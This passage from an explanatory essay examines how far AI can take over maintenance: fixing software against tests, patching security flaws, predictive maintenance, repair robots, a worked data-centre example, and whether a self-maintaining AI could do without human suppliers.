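The scoring is strict, because one early mistake can spoil every later stage. Astra passed 31.6% when scored on each stage's new tests alone. The agents never saw the tests, whereas in Bun's case the model could run more than a million checks and keep correcting its work until they all passed. AI seems to maintain software well when it can use a program to check whether a repair has worked, and much less well when it has to judge the design itself. Maintenance by AI should therefore spread fastest among software with good tests, and owners of neglected systems may first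 have to pay to have tests written.

### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

Security flaws are a good test of whether machines can repair the faults they find. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for automatic security systems in August 2025. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about, and supplied repairs for 11.

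The gap is much wider outside contests. When Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Most were recent discoveries, so maintainers may still fix them. But a maintainer has to confirm each report, correct the code and release a new version, which users then have to install. False reports take time too. In January 2026 the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after receiving a flood of worthless reports, many written with AI.

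Suppose the volunteers who maintain a program can repair 20 flaws a month and receive 15 genuine reports, so they keep up. If AI raises the number of reports to 60, their backlog grows by 40 a month, even though the program is no worse. Attackers with similar AI can now find the same flaws, so the program's users are in more danger.

In the long run, faster discovery could still make software safer. If the program contains 1,000 old flaws and gains 10 new ones a month, volunteers who repair 20 a month need 100 months to clear them all. With AI's help, they might repair 60 a month and finish in 20 months. Sumner's team already works partly this way. A program feeds Bun unusual input around the clock and sends any fault it finds to Claude, which proposes a repair for a person to review.

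### Predicting failures and repairing machines

Predictive maintenance means using measurements from a machine to repair it shortly before it would fail. Backblaze, a company that stores customers' data, reported in 2016 that about 77% of its failed disk drives and about 4% of its working ones had shown at least one of five warning signs. At those rates, in a data centre with 100,000 drives, of which 2,000 fail in a year, about 1,500 of the failing drives would show a warning sign and about 500 would fail without one. Roughly 4,000 healthy drives would also show a warning sign.

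Predicting a failure helps most when the response is easy. Microsoft's engineers reported in 2020 that a system for predicting server failures had cut interruptions to cloud customers by 26% compared with their earlier method. The system can move a customer's programs to another server before the first one fails, but someone still has to repair the faulty server.

Large organisations can be slow to adopt such methods. The Government Accountability Office found in 2022 that the American armed forces had made limited progress with predictive maintenance, at least fifteen years after the Pentagon made it official policy.

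Repair robots mostly do one kind of job in a place that suits them. Gas companies use a robot called CISBOT to seal the joints of cast-iron pipes from inside, with a person controlling it. Microsoft researchers have built prototypes that clean and replace network connectors in data centres. Humanoid robots might eventually do a technician's whole job, but their best-documented work is simpler. Figure, an American robot company, said its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in 11 months at a BMW factory. The robots' forearms broke down more often than any other part.

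Progress is very slow in difficult places. In November 2024 the owner of the wrecked Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan used a remote-controlled device to retrieve its first sample of melted fuel, less than a gram out of an estimated 880 tonnes. Workers had earlier assembled the device's pipes in the wrong order, and then its cameras failed. Few repairs are this hard, and a data centre is one of the easiest places for a robot to work because its owner can design the building and the servers to suit the robot.

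### Who decides to pay

Correctly diagnosing a fault doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it, as the Fern Hollow Bridge showed. In 2017, attackers stole records on about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax through a software flaw for which a patch had been available for two months.

AI can help by making repairs cheaper. Sumner says that without it, his team would have kept fixing individual faults in Bun rather than spend a year rewriting it by hand. But even if repairs are cheaper, soldiers in damp barracks still don't control the defence budget, and an owner who saves money on maintenance may spend it on something new.

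AI companies have less reason than most owners to neglect their equipment, because they lose money within minutes when chips sit idle. Deferred maintenance is therefore less of a problem for AI itself than for bridges and hospitals.

### A data centre that can diagnose every fault

In a data centre with 10,000 servers, an AI that diagnosed every fault correctly and immediately would still have to wait for people to do the work, for suppliers to send parts and for the grid to provide power. The numbers below are invented.

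Each server fails once every 500 days on average, so 20 fail each day. Before the AI arrived, a repair took 4 days, or 96 hours: 4 hours to find the fault, 72 to get the part, and 20 for a technician to come and fit it. The average number of servers out of use is the number that fail each day times the days each repair takes, or 20 × 4 = 80.

| Change, added to those above | Hours per repair | Servers out of use |
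|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 80 |
| AI finds every fault at once | 92 | 77 |
| Robots fit the parts in 2 hours | 74 | 62 |
| The data centre keeps parts in stock | 2 | 2 |

Perfect diagnosis would bring back only three servers, because finding the fault was the shortest delay in a repair. Keeping parts in stock would help far more, and it needs no AI. But only 0.8% of the data centre's servers were out of service, so even perfect maintenance would add very little computing power.

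If deliveries stopped, a stock of 1,800 parts would last 90 days. Half the servers would fail within about a year after that, though robots could delay this by taking working parts from broken machines. To do without suppliers, the AI would have to make its own chips. An advanced chip factory costs around $20 billion and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to build.

Power differs from the other dependencies because losing it stops everything, including the robots. Generators can run until their fuel is gone, which may be long before a replacement transformer arrives. An AI with its own power station would no longer need the grid, but it would have more equipment to maintain and probably fuel to buy. Solar panels don't need fuel, but they and their batteries eventually wear out.

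A Singularity doesn't require a fully independent AI, which would have to run most of an industrial economy, including mines, factories, transport and power stations. Today's data centres rely on thousands of suppliers and still grow quickly, and a superintelligent machine could also buy parts and hire technicians. Its suppliers would limit how fast it could expand, but if each expansion took three years, a 60-year-old could still live to see seven of them by 2048.

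### Who maintains the maintainer?

Robots also break down, so something has to repair them, and something else has to repair the repairer. The total work can still be small, even if this chain of repairs never ends.

In the imaginary data centre, 20 repairs a day take 40 hours of robot work. Suppose every 10 hours of robot work creates one hour of repairs to the robots. The 40 hours create 4 more, those 4 create 0.4, and so on, for a total of about 44.4 hours. If each hour of work creates m hours of further repairs, and m is less than 1, the total is the original work divided by (1 − m). The regress rules out robot upkeep only if m is 1 or more, because the robots then need at least as much repair work as they provide. Ordinary factory robots usually run for thousands of hours between breakdowns, which puts m far below 1, although this estimate leaves out the work of making their spare parts.

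Maintaining the repair robots doesn't require a new kind of machine at each level, because one robot can repair another, just as dentists treat other dentists. As with spare computers, a shared fault could disable all the robots at once, so a careful owner would also keep some robots of a different design, or a few people who can make repairs.

Living things have managed without an outside maintainer for more than three billion years. A bacterium repairs its DNA with proteins that it builds from instructions in the same DNA. When the damage is too great, the cell dies and the descendants of other cells take its place. In lectures in 1949, John von Neumann suggested that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so. If so, greater complexity can make a system better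 at maintaining itself, which is the opposite of what the bold version of the engineering objection predicts.

Living things show that self-maintenance is possible, but they give little idea of when engineers will achieve it. Bacteria also have a simpler supply problem, since they build themselves from common chemicals around them. A 1980 NASA study sketched a factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself, but its designers expected to send the parts that were hardest to make from Earth, including the advanced electronics that an AI would need most.
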